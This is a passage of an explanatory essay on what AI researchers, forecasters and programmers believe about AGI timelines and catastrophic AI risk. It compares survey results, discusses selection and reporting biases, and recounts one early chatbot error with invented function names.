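People who work on AGI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do, and futurists are about as optimistic. However, the medians for futurists and for people outside these three groups come from only six people each. The AGI researchers may know more, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers another explanation, that optimists are more likely to join the field.

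This effect can be large even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 programmers guess when AGI will arrive, their guesses are spread evenly from 2031 to 2130, and only the ten who expect it soonest go to work on it. The median guess of all 100 is about 2080, but the median among those ten is about 2035, even though none of them learned anything by joining the field. Carmack founded an AGI company because he thought AGI was within reach, so his confidence and his choice of work aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

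### What researchers say when someone asks them all

Surveys can reach people who don't give interviews. In a 2016 survey, published in 2017, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Of those who answered, 12 percent thought the argument was quite likely to be right, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely, and 26 percent, the largest group, quite unlikely.

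That survey was the first in a series. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report. AI Impacts conducted the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers thought it as likely as not that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people:

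| Survey year | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The number of years in the last column has fallen by 27 in eight years, so something has changed researchers' minds. It would have stayed the same if they always said that AI was twenty years away. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

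But the dates depend heavily on how the question is phrased. When the researchers estimated when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later. That is hard to reconcile with 2042, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Such a large gap suggests that the researchers don't hold firm views about when this will happen.

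The surveyed researchers also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was about 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. If those who didn't reply were only half as likely as those who did to give a chance of 10 percent or more, the share among all the invited researchers would be about 28 percent, which is still too many to call a fringe.

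Some of the famous opinions look less extreme beside these figures. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent made news in September 2026, but the median researcher had said 10 percent almost two years earlier. His estimate is still more alarming, because it covers only ten years and refers to everyone dying. Andrew Ng's skepticism is not unusual either, since nearly half the researchers put the chance below 10 percent, though someone who says 5 percent isn't dismissing the risk as science fiction. The famous optimists expect advances sooner than their colleagues do. Kurzweil, Carmack and Andrej Karpathy all gave dates between 2029 and about 2035, although not for the same achievement.

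### Forecasters with a track record

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI until it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute partly gets around this by also asking "superforecasters", people who have predicted other events unusually well. It asks for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr.

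The institute's panel of AI experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040, and the median expert predicted that it would be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The experts agreed much less about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize, by 2040. In 2025 a quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. Both groups know the technology, so knowledge of AI alone doesn't settle such a forecast.

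### Smaller surveys and nearer dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, they still put five above 10 percent, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power.

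A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much. The estimates are also surprisingly high when combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely within five years. The risks overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the experts may not have considered the combined probability.

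In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 percent said AGI already exists, while 52 percent said it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow down the most advanced systems, and most considered human misuse a major risk. Even a random sample of that size could be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

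All these people are researchers or other specialists, a much smaller group than working programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 people in 2025. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 percent trusted it, while 64 percent saw no threat to their jobs. These answers are about tools and jobs, so they don't show whether ordinary programmers share Joy's fear of a catastrophe.

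### What distorts the opinions people hear

Reporters prefer striking remarks to careful ones, and people with striking views are more willing to talk. AI Impacts measured the effect by comparing public predictions with surveys of similar people. Dates in the surveys were about ten years later on average, though the gap ranged from 23 years later to two years earlier. The data are more than a decade old and the groups only roughly match, but someone who follows AI through the news will probably think researchers expect it sooner than they actually do.

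Laboratory staff are harder to judge because their early access to results and their shares in the company can both lead them to predict rapid progress, and an outsider can't tell which one did. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

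She was one of twelve current and former employees in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Another put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade admits that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. The AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, probably underrepresent the people with the newest information, because invitations go to people who have published at major conferences and in a leading journal, and the leading companies now publish less there.

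An engineer's opinion deserves more weight when it goes against their own interest or their earlier opinion. Donald Knuth had nothing to sell when he praised Claude's solution, and he had previously decided that such research wasn't for him. His praise is better evidence of what AI can do than the same words from an Anthropic executive would be.

Outsiders have no such stake, but they may be judging an outdated version of the tool. The first time Brooks used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chip. It gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's system, with names that looked exactly right, but the functions didn't exist, so his program wouldn't link. A coding agent today can try to link the program, read the error and try another approach. Brooks has kept up with the change, and wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants no longer cause programmers that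 kind of trouble.
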